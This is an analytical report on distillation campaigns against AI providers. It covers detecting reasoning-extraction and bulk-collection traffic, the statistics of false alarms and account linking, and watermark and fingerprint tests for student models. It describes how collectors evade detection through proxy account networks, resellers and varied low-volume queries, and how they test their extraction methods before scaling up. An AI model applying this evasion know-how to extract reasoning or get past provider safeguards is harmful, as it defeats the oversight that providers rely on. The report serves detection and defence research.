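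Changes in traffic over time can also reveal a campaign. According to Anthropic, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Another developer, which Anthropic does not name, first sent over 12,000 requests that each tried a different way of extracting Claude's reasoning, then used the methods that worked in a larger campaign. A provider that notices such a trial run may be able to act before the main collection begins.

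Requests for hidden reasoning are the easiest to screen individually, because a classifier can examine both the customer's request and what the model is about to reveal. OpenAI tested its screening with six AI models that adapted their attacks to the responses. 日本時事新聞 reports that attempts to extract reasoning about an earlier question succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra's original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra's. For reasoning about the current question, success fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. Both the model and the safeguards had changed, so the figures do not show how much the screening contributed.

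### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a provider has a million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to collectors. Its detector flags 95% of the collectors and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. That makes 950 collectors and 9,990 honest customers, so only about 9% of the flagged accounts are collectors. In general, if b is the share of accounts that belong to collectors, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

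share of flagged accounts that are collectors = d·b / (d·b + f·(1 − b)).

Catching every collector would raise the share only from 8.7% to 9.1%. Reducing false alarms helps far more:

| False-alarm rate | Honest accounts flagged | Share of flagged accounts that are collectors |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,990 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 49% |
| 0.01% | About 100 | 90% |

Providers publish few false-alarm rates. 日本時事新聞 reports that Anthropic said in October that its new classifiers against reasoning extraction block under 0.1% of legitimate requests. Because this rate is per request, heavy users are more likely to be wrongly blocked at least once. If the rate were exactly 0.1% and errors were independent, a customer who sent 1,000 legitimate requests would have a 63% chance of at least one wrongful block. Anthropic also charges for blocked requests, which it acknowledges is a drawback. OpenAI's November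 statement gives no false-alarm rate, so the number of accounts it acts against each week cannot show how accurate its detection is.

### Linking accounts

A provider can reduce false alarms by judging connected accounts together. Suppose the million accounts in the example fall into groups of 20, linked by payment cards, network addresses or software. The collectors then make up 50 groups, and the honest customers make up the other 49,950. The provider investigates a group only if the detector flags at least five of its members.

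Nearly every collector group meets this condition. If false alarms occur independently across honest accounts, the chance that five or more accounts in an honest group of 20 trigger the detector is about 1.4 in a million, so the provider should expect to investigate no honest groups. With linking, even a detector that recognises only 30% of collector accounts would find 76% of their groups.

In practice, false alarms are seldom independent, because colleagues often do the same work with the same software. If the 1% false-alarm rate came from 1% of honest groups in which every account looked suspicious, the provider would investigate about 500 honest groups and 50 collector groups, so the share of collectors would again be 9%. Linking accounts therefore helps most when the links themselves are evidence of deception, such as one stolen card paying for accounts that supposedly belong to different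 people.

Anthropic says it tries to attribute suspicious accounts to a particular organisation before it acts, so that it can remove them together. In February, it described a proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced any that Anthropic banned. Banning accounts one at a time does little against such a network, and even a larger ban may not end the collection. When Anthropic closed a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba had used, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool.

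Some accounts in the new pool had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so a shared account does not always identify the developer behind a request. Resellers also mix distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. A payment or network link may show only that two people bought access from the same reseller. Those customers may be breaking the provider's rules on where it sells access, but most are probably not training a model. 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese report, uses a word for collective punishment to describe OpenAI's bans of whole account networks.

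### Requests that look ordinary

Grading requests look ordinary individually, and they can look ordinary in bulk too. A software firm testing its customer-service chatbot may ask a stronger model to score thousands of replies against the same rubric every night. Consistent grading requires repetitive prompts, and the stronger model may return only a number, so a classifier that looks for leaked reasoning finds nothing. Even the repeated, shuffled comparisons that DeepSeek used to build its own reward model would not stand out, since careful evaluators make them too.

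In the DeepSeek case, Anthropic cites shared payment methods, identical patterns and matching timing across accounts as evidence of coordination, and it used request metadata to trace the accounts to particular researchers. The grading prompts show what DeepSeek wanted from Claude, but they would probably not have been enough to identify the company.

A small set of varied, hard questions is also difficult to detect. The threshold mentioned earlier for a successful attack was roughly 10,000 transcripts. Spread over 500 accounts and 40 days, that is one request per account every two days. If the questions come from different subjects and have no common template, the provider can't identify the collector by volume or structure and has to rely on links between the accounts. But maintaining many separate identities costs the collector money, and writing varied questions takes work.

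Some developers can obtain a model's outputs without sending it any requests themselves. SenseTime bought conversations that intermediaries had recorded from Claude's users, according to Anthropic, and MiniMax set up a proxy service through a shell company, apparently to record such conversations itself. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this trade harder to stop than direct collection. The prompts come from ordinary users, so they are as varied as normal traffic. A provider may be able to identify the reseller, but the reseller's traffic does not show who later buys the transcripts.

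### Identity checks, privacy and research

Since most alarms are false, a provider needs a further test before banning anyone. Anthropic can require customers to verify their identity when it sees signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. It has also tightened checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because fraudsters used these routes most often.

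An identity check makes it more likely that a banned customer is a collector, but it still makes errors. Suppose the provider in the example asks all 10,940 flagged customers for identification, and 80% of the collectors and 5% of the honest customers fail or refuse. The provider would ban 760 collectors and about 500 honest customers, and 190 collectors would pass. Checks on new customers also don't stop collectors from using keys stolen from existing customers, since those accounts belong to real companies.

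The advisory's suggestion of secretly altering answers carries a different risk, because customers who receive worse answers may never find out, whereas banned customers know and can appeal. If a provider acted on the detector alone, it would mislead more than ten honest customers for every collector. The agencies recommend the measure only for activity that a provider has identified with high confidence, which should reduce this harm. But according to CyberInsider, they also report that collectors run quality checks to notice altered responses, so collectors may be the most likely to detect the change. The earlier experiments with partly altered training data suggest that the measure would also have to reach most of a collector's data to be effective.

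Detection intrudes on customers' privacy. To link accounts, a provider has to keep and compare records of its customers' payments, locations and prompts, including those of people it has no reason to suspect. Its investigators may also read sensitive material. Anthropic's September report describes surveillance footage of a tracked person in Chengdu and working passwords for a Russian government database. Customers of Moonshot and DeepSeek had entered this material, probably without knowing that Claude would receive it. Anthropic says the two developers exposed the data by forwarding it, but Anthropic learned of it by examining the conversations. A provider could limit the intrusion by comparing metadata and prompt templates first and letting staff read full conversations only once other evidence points to a campaign.

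In Senate testimony, Helen Toner (2026) described a trade-off between preventing misuse of all kinds and keeping AI products easy to use. This trade-off affects researchers who study language models especially strongly. To measure a model's ability, they may send thousands of hard questions in a fixed format, often from new or educational accounts, and to study its reasoning they ask it to explain itself. The experiments in which Javaheri and colleagues trained student models on commercial models' summaries would have matched several of the signals above. Google counts researchers among the sources of extraction attempts but doesn't say how many had a commercial purpose.

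SecureWorld reports that the agencies want providers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators when they alter responses. To do so, a provider must know who these people are, which favours established institutions over independent researchers. Evaluators known to the provider also cannot be sure they are testing the same service that ordinary customers receive.

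## Testing whether a suspect model was trained on the teacher

Customer records can link accounts to a developer, but they don't show whether anyone trained a model on the teacher's answers. To find out, an examiner can check the suspect model for a fingerprint, a sign that it learned from a particular teacher. The provider can plant a fingerprint in the teacher's answers beforehand, or the examiner can look for one that arose naturally.

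### What the examiner has to decide

The examiner starts from the null hypothesis that the suspect never trained on the teacher's text. The p-value is the probability that a model that never trained on that text would look at least as suspicious as this one. If the p-value falls below a threshold, the examiner rejects the null hypothesis.

The limit is the rate of false accusations the examiner will accept, so the examiner has to set it before seeing any results. At a limit of 1%, testing 500 innocent models would produce about five false accusations. Testing one innocent model separately in 20 subjects would give an 18% chance of at least one false accusation, if the tests were independent.

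How much a test can detect depends on the examiner's access to the suspect model. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes an open suspect, whose token probabilities the examiner can read, from a closed one, which returns only text. Detection also depends on whether the provider still has the exact answers that the suspect's developer collected. Sander and colleagues think the provider usually will not have them, because the developer can hide its identity by using other people's accounts.

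When a suspect model is closed, an examiner also risks reading the teacher's own text, because the service may forward requests to the teacher. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some customers' requests to Claude.

The examiner also needs to know how closely a model that was not trained on the teacher would resemble it. *Poster* (2026), a preliminary study of how to infer distillation, fine-tunes some comparison models on the teacher's reasoning and trains others independently. Its p-value estimates how often an independently trained model would resemble the teacher at least as much as the suspect does. The two groups separated completely in the study's test. But 50 independent models are too few to directly measure a false-accusation rate of one in 1,000, and the suspect may differ from all of them.

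### Watermarks that survive in a student

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced a watermark that much of this work builds on. Before the model picks each token, the software uses a secret key and the last few tokens to choose a fixed share of the vocabulary, called the green list. It then raises the scores of the tokens on that list. Readers don't notice the watermark, but anyone with the key can detect it by counting the green tokens. One sample passage contains 28 green tokens, while a human writer would be expected to produce 9.

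If a text of N tokens contains G green ones, and γ is the share expected by chance, then

z = (G − γN) / √(γ(1 − γ)N).

With γ = 0.25, an innocent model should produce about 250 green tokens in 1,000. If the suspect produces 300, z is 50/√187.5, or about 3.65. An innocent model would score that high only about once in several thousand tests.

A student usually inherits a much weaker pattern. If only 25.5% of its tokens are green, the examiner needs more than 70,000 tokens to reach a z of 3.09, which corresponds to a false-accusation rate of 0.1%.

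Sander and colleagues call text radioactive if it leaves a detectable trace in models trained on it. They had Llama 2 write 100,000 instructions with answers, then fine-tuned an older Llama model, the student, on datasets with different proportions of watermarked text. With access to the student's probabilities, they got p-values below 10⁻⁵ when 5% of the training data was watermarked. With access only to the student's text, they needed about 10% and roughly 10,000 queries. If the provider had kept the exact answers, 1% was enough with either kind of access.

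They also found that such a test can easily flag an innocent model. The trace appears mainly after phrases the student saw in training, so the examiner prompts the suspect with watermarked text. This text is full of green tokens, and models tend to repeat their prompts. A model that had never trained on watermarked data therefore got p-values below 10⁻³⁰ until the researchers excluded phrases that appeared in the prompt. The average p-value was then 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected for innocent models.

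Claude's text now carries a watermark too. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the EU's AI Act as the reason. The method changes the source of randomness behind each choice of word and does not favour particular words overall. For detecting distillation, it has several weaknesses:

- It leaves little trace in code and factual text, where often only one token is right. Coding is what several of the accused developers reportedly wanted most.
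- On some older models, it may be unreliable when customers change the sampling settings, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*.
- Anthropic announced it in August 2026, so answers collected in the campaigns it reported up to July probably don't carry it.
- It contains nothing about the customer. A trace in a student could show that Claude's text was in the training data, but not how the text got there.

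Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, developed a more sensitive test for closed suspects:

1. They ask the suspect 1,900 questions from one subject, such as mathematics.
2. The teacher answers other questions in that subject under the real key and under 999 decoy keys that it has never used for customers.
3. For each set of answers, they calculate how the weights of a small probe model would have to move to make those answers more probable.
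4. They remove the directions that the answers of ordinary models have in common, such as those due to subject and format.
5. They rank the 1,000 keys by how closely the remaining direction matches the suspect's.

For an innocent suspect, the real key has a one in 1,000 chance of coming first. The researchers ran the test on 1,200 students, built from 24 different starting models, of a 14-billion-parameter teacher. At a false-accusation rate of 0.1%, the test detected 79% of the students when the watermark depended on one preceding token and 45% when it depended on three. The 2024 method detected 29% and 1.3%, respectively.

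In a separate experiment, though, the new test did no better than chance when 10% or less of the training data was watermarked. Sander and colleagues had succeeded at 10%, but with far more training text and a watermark that distorted the teacher's probabilities. The share of watermarked data needed for detection therefore depends on the watermark and the amount of training text.

### Choosing tokens a student will learn

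An ordinary watermark raises all green tokens equally, including those a student is unlikely to adopt. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, adapt antidistillation sampling so that it makes a student easier to detect instead of less capable. They use a proxy student to score each token y:

Δ(y) = q(y) · (g(y) − L).

Here q(y) is the proxy's probability for token y, g(y) is 1 if the token is green and 0 if not, and L is the total probability the proxy gives to green tokens. The teacher then samples using the antidistillation sampling formula, with this score in place of the penalty.

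Suppose a solution for f(40) can open with one of three words, and the teacher and proxy give them the same probabilities. With a temperature of 1 and a strength λ of 5, the method compares as follows with an ordinary watermark that suppresses "Consider" equally:

| Opening | On the green list | Unmarked | Ordinary watermark | Antidistillation fingerprinting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Put" | Yes | 60% | 80% | 87% |
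| "Consider" | No | 30% | 6% | 6% |
| "Suppose" | Yes | 10% | 13% | 7% |

The fingerprint strengthens a habit the student was already likely to learn, and it avoids promoting the less natural choice.

To test a suspect, the examiner gives it n texts to continue and measures ḡ, the average share of green tokens among its next tokens. Xu and colleagues calculate

p = exp(−2n(ḡ − γ)²).

With n = 1,000, γ = 0.5 and ḡ = 0.55, p is 0.7%. This formula is deliberately conservative; the z-score would give about 0.08% for the same count.

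On GSM8K, with the teacher equally accurate under both methods, the fingerprint gave a p-value of 0.01 and the ordinary watermark 0.09. The fingerprint's result is clearly better but would still fail a limit of 0.001. Stronger settings lower the teacher's accuracy, which fell to 52% in one experiment. A provider could spare most customers this loss by marking only the answers it sends to suspected copiers. However, a student may then train on a mixture of marked and unmarked answers, and the signal faded as the marked share fell.

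### Marking how a conclusion is put together

*The Shape of Ownership* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes PROSE, a method that marks the structure of a sentence's meaning instead of its tokens. "Dividing 600 by 40 gives 15" and "f(40) is 15 because 600/40 is 15" report the same result but relate the calculation to it differently. The teacher's owner chooses a private set of such structures for one subject. Another model writes solutions whose final sentences follow these structures, and the owner fine-tunes the teacher on the solutions and an equal number of ordinary examples. Software checks the structure by turning sentences into graphs of their meaning, ignoring the particular words and numbers.

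The examiner asks a suspect 100 new questions and counts the conclusions that match. Some match by accident, at a rate the researchers bound at 2.95% from tests on unmarked models. For a false-accusation rate of one in 1,000, the threshold is

100 × 0.0295 + √(50 · ln 1000) ≈ 21.5,

which they round up to 22. They then trained students on 1,000 of the marked teacher's answers. When 50 of the questions were mathematics problems, the marked subject, 57 of the student's 100 conclusions matched. With more mathematics the count settled at around 90, and with none the test detected nothing. Five competing fingerprints failed in every one of these distillation tests.

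The result is impressive for so few examples, but all the mathematics solutions came from the marked teacher. If a developer mixed those 50 with 500 from elsewhere, the student might learn to write its conclusions differently. The distillation tests also used a model with only 3 billion parameters. An owner has to design new structures for each subject and keep them secret. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that someone who worked out the structures could filter or rewrite them.

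### Signs that nobody planted

Most models already on the market learned from text without a planted fingerprint. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, look for natural traces by comparing the suspect with an earlier model from the same family. For each candidate teacher, they calculate

score = ℓ_R − ℓ_S,

where ℓ_R and ℓ_S are the earlier model's and the suspect's average loss per token on the teacher's text. Suppose the suspect's loss is 0.8 on text from teacher A and 0.7 on text from teacher B. That alone points to B. But if the earlier model's losses were 1.2 and 0.8, the suspect has moved 0.4 towards A and only 0.1 towards B, so A is the likelier teacher.

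In the main test, the method picked R1 from ten candidates as the teacher of all seven real distilled models. Deciding whether any of the candidates was the teacher was harder. In one experiment, the researchers set the detection threshold without examples from the true teacher and then removed that teacher from the list. The method wrongly named another model in 5 of 19 cases.

The examiner needs the suspect's token probabilities, which most hosted models don't reveal. The examiner also needs the teacher's reasoning traces. When Rawat and colleagues used only R1's final answers, the method identified none of the seven models. A provider could run the test with its own hidden traces, but outsiders could not repeat it.

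The researchers also applied the method to models whose teachers, if any, are unknown. Alibaba's QwQ-32B looked closest to R1, while R1 looked closest to OpenAI's o1 and an earlier version of QwQ. OpenAI's gpt-oss looked closest to R1 and the earlier QwQ, but the researchers had compared it with GPT-2 XL, a much older model, because they lacked a better reference. They call these findings preliminary because today's models may have learned from one another through long chains. One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which has accused DeepSeek of distilling its models.

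They also describe a behavioural fingerprint of o1, which uses unusual characters more often than other models. Four students trained on o1's text showed the same tendency. But Google's Gemma 3 12B, which the researchers did not expect to have learned from o1, showed it about two-thirds as strongly as the student with the weakest tendency.

If the suspect model is closed, an examiner can reverse the comparison and measure the probability the teacher assigns to the suspect's text. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (Huang, Tong and Chen, 2026) does this for models that handle images and text. It compares the suspect's result with those of reference models, because easy tasks and shared training data can make unrelated models agree.

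### Tracing individual sentences

Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, trace the origin of each sentence a distilled model writes. They calculate the sentence's average token probability under the teacher, the student before distillation, and the distilled student. Differences between the three determine its category, as in these invented examples:

| Category | Teacher | Student before | Student after |
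|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by both models | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| From the teacher | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| From the original student | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Already in both, boosted by distillation | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

In three models known to be distilled, most sentences came from the teacher or were in the boosted category. Sentences from the teacher were most common early in a solution, where the model analyses the question and plans its next steps.

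This method is better at explaining a known case of distillation than at proving a disputed one. It requires all three models, and it does not provide a false-accusation rate. A student that learned similar sentences from a different teacher could produce the same pattern.

### When a model gives another model's name

If a model says it is Claude or ChatGPT when asked its name, that doesn't prove its developer queried the teacher. People post chatbot conversations online, and the 2023 imitation study trained its students on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. A model trained on such pages may answer "Which model are you?" with the name that appeared most often in its training data. Chatbot text can also enter a dataset by accident. Sander and colleagues mention crowd workers who use ChatGPT to do the writing they are paid for.

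Suppose that, when asked what they are, 60% of models distilled from a teacher sometimes give the teacher's name, as do 30% of models trained only on web text. A suspect giving that name would then only double the odds that it was distilled. The evidence would be stronger if the suspect's base model never gave the name and the fine-tuned version often did, though the name could still have come from a third party's dataset. On a hosted service, the operator might also have forwarded the question to the teacher. A suspect giving its own name is weak evidence against distillation, because a developer can easily train it to do so.

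### Rewriting, mixtures and further training

A real training run may rewrite the teacher's text, combine several sources, and continue with other training. The studies have tested only some of these conditions:

| Sign | Rewritten training text | Mixed data | Intermediate teacher | Later reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited watermark | Hidden from text-only tests | Newest test at chance with 10% or less marked | Untested, probably much weaker | Survives |
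| Antidistillation fingerprinting | Untested | Fades as the marked share falls | Untested | Untested |
| PROSE | Untested | 5% in the marked subject was enough | Untested | Untested |
| Comparison with an earlier model | Unclear which writer it would name | Several teachers not resolved | May name the wrong ancestor | Not tested separately |
| Sentence tracing | Untested | Compared with one teacher at a time | Cannot separate similar teachers | Untested |
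| Giving another model's name | Easy to remove | Any source can supply the name | Can pass along the chain | Easy to train away |

PROSE should resist rewriting better than a token watermark, because a paraphrase often keeps the relation between a calculation and its result. Sun and colleagues could still detect PROSE's watermark after translating a marked model's replies into another language and back, and after fine-tuning the marked model on other data. But they ran these tests on the marked model itself, and a student trained on rewritten text might not inherit the structures.

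Chang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning left the watermark intact, and their test flagged every student trained this way at a 5% false-accusation rate. Further fine-tuning on unmarked reasoning text reduced detection to between 3% and 6%, about what chance would produce, while the students became slightly more accurate. The weights still held a trace of the watermark, and a test with access to them and to the copier's own training text detected at least 92% of these students. A model with published weights is therefore much easier to examine than a hosted one.

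A model may carry a trace of Claude even if its developer never used Claude. This could happen if one developer distils Claude and publishes the student, and a second developer trains on the student's answers. The trace would be weaker in the second model than in the first. If each step preserved a tenth of the excess of green tokens, each step would multiply the amount of text the examiner needs by a hundred.

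### Why grades and tasks leave so little evidence

All the planted marks depend on the student learning to predict the teacher's words. Ten thousand solutions of 2,000 tokens each contain 20 million tokens, and fine-tuning trains the student to predict each one. Even a slight bias in the teacher's word choices can build up over that much text.

A grade leaves almost no room for a watermark. If the teacher replies "A" when the first of two solutions is better, a watermark that changed the reply to "B" would make the grade wrong. DeepSeek needed 264,000 comparisons for its reward model, which is about 33 kilobytes at one bit each. The student then learns from its own attempts, and the grades only affect which of those attempts become more probable.

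In reinforcement learning, the student usually learns to produce better answers, not to predict the questions, so it may not learn a watermark that the teacher's wording of a task could carry. If the teacher writes the problem about g(15) and the student solves it in its own words, the solution need not resemble the teacher's text. A student might pick up a grader's biases, such as a preference for long answers, but many graders share those.

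None of these studies tested students that received only grades or tasks, so some trace may survive. For now, an examiner who suspects this kind of transfer has to rely on account records, training files or testimony.

### Proof of training and proof of benefit

A very small p-value is strong evidence of a trace of the teacher in the student, but it doesn't show that the training made the student better. Rawat and colleagues identified the teacher of a 1.5-billion-parameter student trained on only 32 examples, which would normally teach a model very little.

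In the 2024 watermark study, the test gave p-values below 10⁻³⁰ when all the fine-tuning data was watermarked. Yet the student's average on four tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and programming was 15.7%, the same as before fine-tuning. Its score on a broad academic exam did rise, from 28.4% to 31.0%. Chang and colleagues' test usually missed students that had failed to learn the task, but at a false-accusation rate of 0.1%, it flagged 56% of students built from a small Llama safety model, although they solved fewer than 4% of GSM8K problems.

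Liu and colleagues come closer to measuring the benefit of the teacher's text. In one of their distilled models, correct solutions contained more sentences from the teacher in their early stages than incorrect ones did. This is a correlation, and easier problems might lead to both more of the teacher's sentences early on and more correct answers. To show that the teacher's text caused an improvement, someone would have to train the same starting model with and without it and compare the results. The suspect's developer could do this, but an outside examiner seldom has the rest of the training data.

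## Estimating how much rival developers gain

American officials and people familiar with Chinese developers disagree about how much those developers have gained from American models. According to CyberScoop, the agencies behind the September advisory wrote that distillation campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of the six accused companies' development strategy. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that two people familiar with the developers' operations called distillation one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

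The advisory's claim differs from the official's. A company can build its strategy around collected answers and still gain little from them. Calling distillation the main reason the gap narrowed requires estimating how good the Chinese models would have been without it.

Other American assessments are more cautious. In a White House memo quoted by ASIS International, Michael Kratsios warned that distillation could yield products that appear comparable "on select benchmarks". Toner (2026) said in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that distillation clearly helps Chinese developers but is unlikely to be the main reason they keep up, and that public information does not show how much it helps. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* calls for sanctions but accepts that outsiders can hardly measure the benefit, which probably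 varies with the skill being copied and how well a lab can use the data.

### What the documents show

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. It found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use, with software to automate the collection and specialist workers to prepare the training material. The examples include:

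- In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini, and made 10,750 bilingual examples for training a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model.
- In 2025, Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, then refined and scored it before training smaller Qwen models.
- In 2026, researchers from the same university and the delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for coordinating several programming agents, and used them to help train a smaller model.

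A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because developers can use one expensive query repeatedly. Chinese government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper but do not tell companies to distil American models.

The review is good evidence that the practice is common, and others can check papers and patents, unlike the providers' traffic records. It is much weaker evidence of the size of the gain. These three projects used models that were not the strongest of their time or trained students for narrow purposes, and a company would have little reason to publish how it trained its best model on a rival's answers.

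*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, the online companion to an October 2026 report by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, attributes at least 44.8 million Claude exchanges to four Chinese companies. SCSP did not measure this traffic but compiled Anthropic's allegations, which cover different periods. The four figures it lists add up to 45.35 million. It gives 28.8 million exchanges for Alibaba, although Anthropic had raised its figure to 151 million in September. The companion acknowledges that nobody has independently verified the counts and that benchmark scores cannot show how much of a model's performance comes from distillation rather than Chinese engineering. It is a useful collection of claims, but it adds no independent evidence of how much the companies gained.

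### From exchanges to tokens

In February 2026, Lambert estimated in Interconnects how much text Moonshot and MiniMax had collected. Anthropic had attributed about 16.4 million exchanges to the two companies. If each response contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, the total would be

16.4 million × 10,000 = 164 billion tokens, or 16.4 million × 25,000 = 410 billion.

Lambert rounds this to 150 to 400 billion tokens. For comparison, the fine-tuning set for Olmo 3, an open model that Lambert helped develop, contained about 20 billion. Lambert considers a set ten times that size reasonable and thinks the collected text could meaningfully improve a model's later training.

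The estimate depends heavily on the assumed length of an exchange. A programming agent usually works in many short steps, and each request repeats the conversation so far. Suppose a task takes 40 steps and each adds 500 tokens. The average exchange then contains 10,250 tokens, which is within Lambert's range, but only 500 of them are new, and some of those are tool output rather than Claude's writing.

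| New tokens per exchange | Total for 16.4 million exchanges | Compared with Olmo 3's fine-tuning set |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 8 billion | 0.4 times |
| 2,000 | 33 billion | 1.6 times |
| 10,000 | 164 billion | 8 times |
| 25,000 | 410 billion | 20 times |

The higher figures are plausible if the companies mostly collected long reasoning or whole files of code. Without samples of the traffic, nobody outside Anthropic and the two developers can tell which row is closest to the truth.

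The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, uses Lambert's estimate in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) to argue that the gain is large. CNAS divides the tokens among DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax and says each share would exceed R1's entire fine-tuning set, about 6.4 billion tokens, "by orders of magnitude". An equal share would be 8 to 21 times the size of that set, or roughly one order of magnitude, and the actual shares were far from equal. At Lambert's rates, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges contain 1.5 to 3.8 billion tokens, less than R1's set. Lambert expected those exchanges to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model.

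Even an exact token count would not measure how much a developer gains. A developer may use a teacher to clean existing data, spending many tokens to get a few good training examples. When the teacher grades a student's work instead, a one-letter grade can affect how the student learns from thousands of tokens of its own text. Additional solutions also tend to teach less once a student has seen many similar ones. The research institute Epoch AI, in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, so a developer with 400 billion should not expect a hundred times the improvement. A student can also do worse after training on a stronger teacher's text than on a weaker one's, as the experiments with R1 and QwQ showed.

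The developer also needs computing power to use what it collects. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that a student's abilities depend partly on the number of outputs and the compute available for training.

### Why sceptics expect a modest gain

Lambert's main objection is that the teacher's text is used near the start of the process, before a long stretch of filtering and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, generating attempts takes most of the computing power, and the student has to generate those attempts itself. In August, Lambert concluded that distillation was becoming less important because reinforcement learning now accounts for more of a model's final performance.

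The strongest teachers are also hard to use. The OpenThoughts and Olmo teams had great difficulty updating their training recipes to use them, and Lambert says the best teacher is often a smaller, unexpected model. An expensive model such as Fable could grade a student's attempts during reinforcement learning, but Lambert thinks this would cost too much and the grades would be too unreliable to produce a large gain. Lambert also doubts that Fable 5 came out early enough to help train Kimi K3, although the American agencies say Moonshot used it for that.

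Some sceptics go further and argue that a developer can do without a teacher altogether. It can fine-tune its model on the model's own correct solutions, and repeat this until the model succeeds often enough for reinforcement learning to work. DeepSeek showed that even this preparation is unnecessary when it trained R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, from a base model by reinforcement learning alone. Its reasoning was sometimes hard to read and mixed languages, but it solved hard problems. (This was not a perfectly clean test, because a base model trained on web pages has probably read some text by other models.)

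On this view, the hard parts of reinforcement learning are building varied practice environments, writing checkers that a model cannot fool, and keeping training stable when many machines generate attempts at once. Claude's solutions help with none of these. But a developer could ask a teacher to write the problems and the checkers. Lambert says finding good prompts, especially ones that come with an environment for later practice, is often the hardest part of building a fine-tuning set. Anthropic says Zhipu collected new tasks as well as solutions.

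The sceptics' case is strongest against the idea that Chinese models would stop improving without American teacher models, and weaker against the claim that teachers save developers time and money, which most sceptics accept.

### What a head start is worth

CNAS argues that early examples make every later stage more productive, because a student that succeeds more often learns more from reinforcement learning. The developer can then use the improved model to make better training data for its successor.

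The size of this effect depends on how often the student already succeeds. If it solves a problem with probability p, it needs an average of 1/p attempts to produce one correct solution. Suppose a teacher's examples raise p from one in 1,000 to one in 20. The average falls from 1,000 attempts to 20. If each attempt uses 20,000 tokens, the developer saves nearly 20 million tokens on that problem. If the examples instead raise p from 30% to 40%, the average falls only from 3.3 attempts to 2.5.

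This is why a teacher should help most in a domain that is new to the student. Lambert accepts this and cites CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics on which American laboratories were far ahead, as an example. A developer could collect solutions to physics problems and use them for a first round of fine-tuning. In February, Lambert also wrote that a laboratory without a full training process for some skill could get a "massive" boost from a little distilled data.

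Epoch AI tried to estimate how much computing power distillation saves overall. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into Qwen models, the students did as well on GPQA Diamond as models that had used several times more compute in their initial training. On MATH, the saving was a hundredfold or more. Epoch AI distrusts such large gains on single tests and also looked at broader evidence. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only part of its recipe, so that saving is an upper limit on distillation's contribution. From this admittedly patchy evidence, Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the compute needed for broad abilities severalfold.

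That would be a large benefit, but it would not offset the whole American advantage. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. If distillation cut compute needs to a quarter, a developer with a tenth of its rival's compute would still need 2.5 times what it had to match that rival. The estimate may also be too high for American teachers, because users can see R1's full reasoning but not that of the leading American models.

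Developers can save even more when they control the teacher. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) cites a developer's report that on-policy distillation used about a tenth as many GPU hours as reinforcement learning and gave better results. But a Chinese developer could do this only with its own specialist models or an open-weight model, not with Claude.

### Data that a developer could get elsewhere

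A developer's gain also depends on what it would use if it lost access to the teacher model. American laboratories buy solutions and practice tasks from companies that pay programmers, scientists and other experts to write them. Interconnected, a newsletter whose author visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories in 2026, found no comparable industry in China. One team had tried Chinese suppliers and found the quality too poor.

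CNAS treats the shortage as evidence that Chinese developers may depend on distillation. Interconnected says money and demand can solve the shortage, and expects that cutting off distillation would cause only a temporary setback. Both could be right, since developers could depend on distillation now and replace it later. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* reports that the business of supplying reinforcement learning data is now growing quickly in China.

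Interconnected also argued that small independent laboratories needed distillation most, because large technology companies could use data from their other businesses. It noted that Anthropic had not accused any of these large companies. Anthropic has since accused Alibaba of the biggest campaign of all. Alibaba may have found Claude's answers cheaper or better than its own data, but the accusation makes the distinction between small laboratories and large companies less convincing.

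CNAS also argues from the companies' behaviour that it would be a "remarkable strategic error" for competitive firms to invest so much in something that was not worthwhile. This is a good reason to think they expected a benefit, but it does not show a large one, because access through resellers and shared subscriptions can be cheap, and a company may spend a modest sum to save a modest amount of work.

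### What the gap between countries can show

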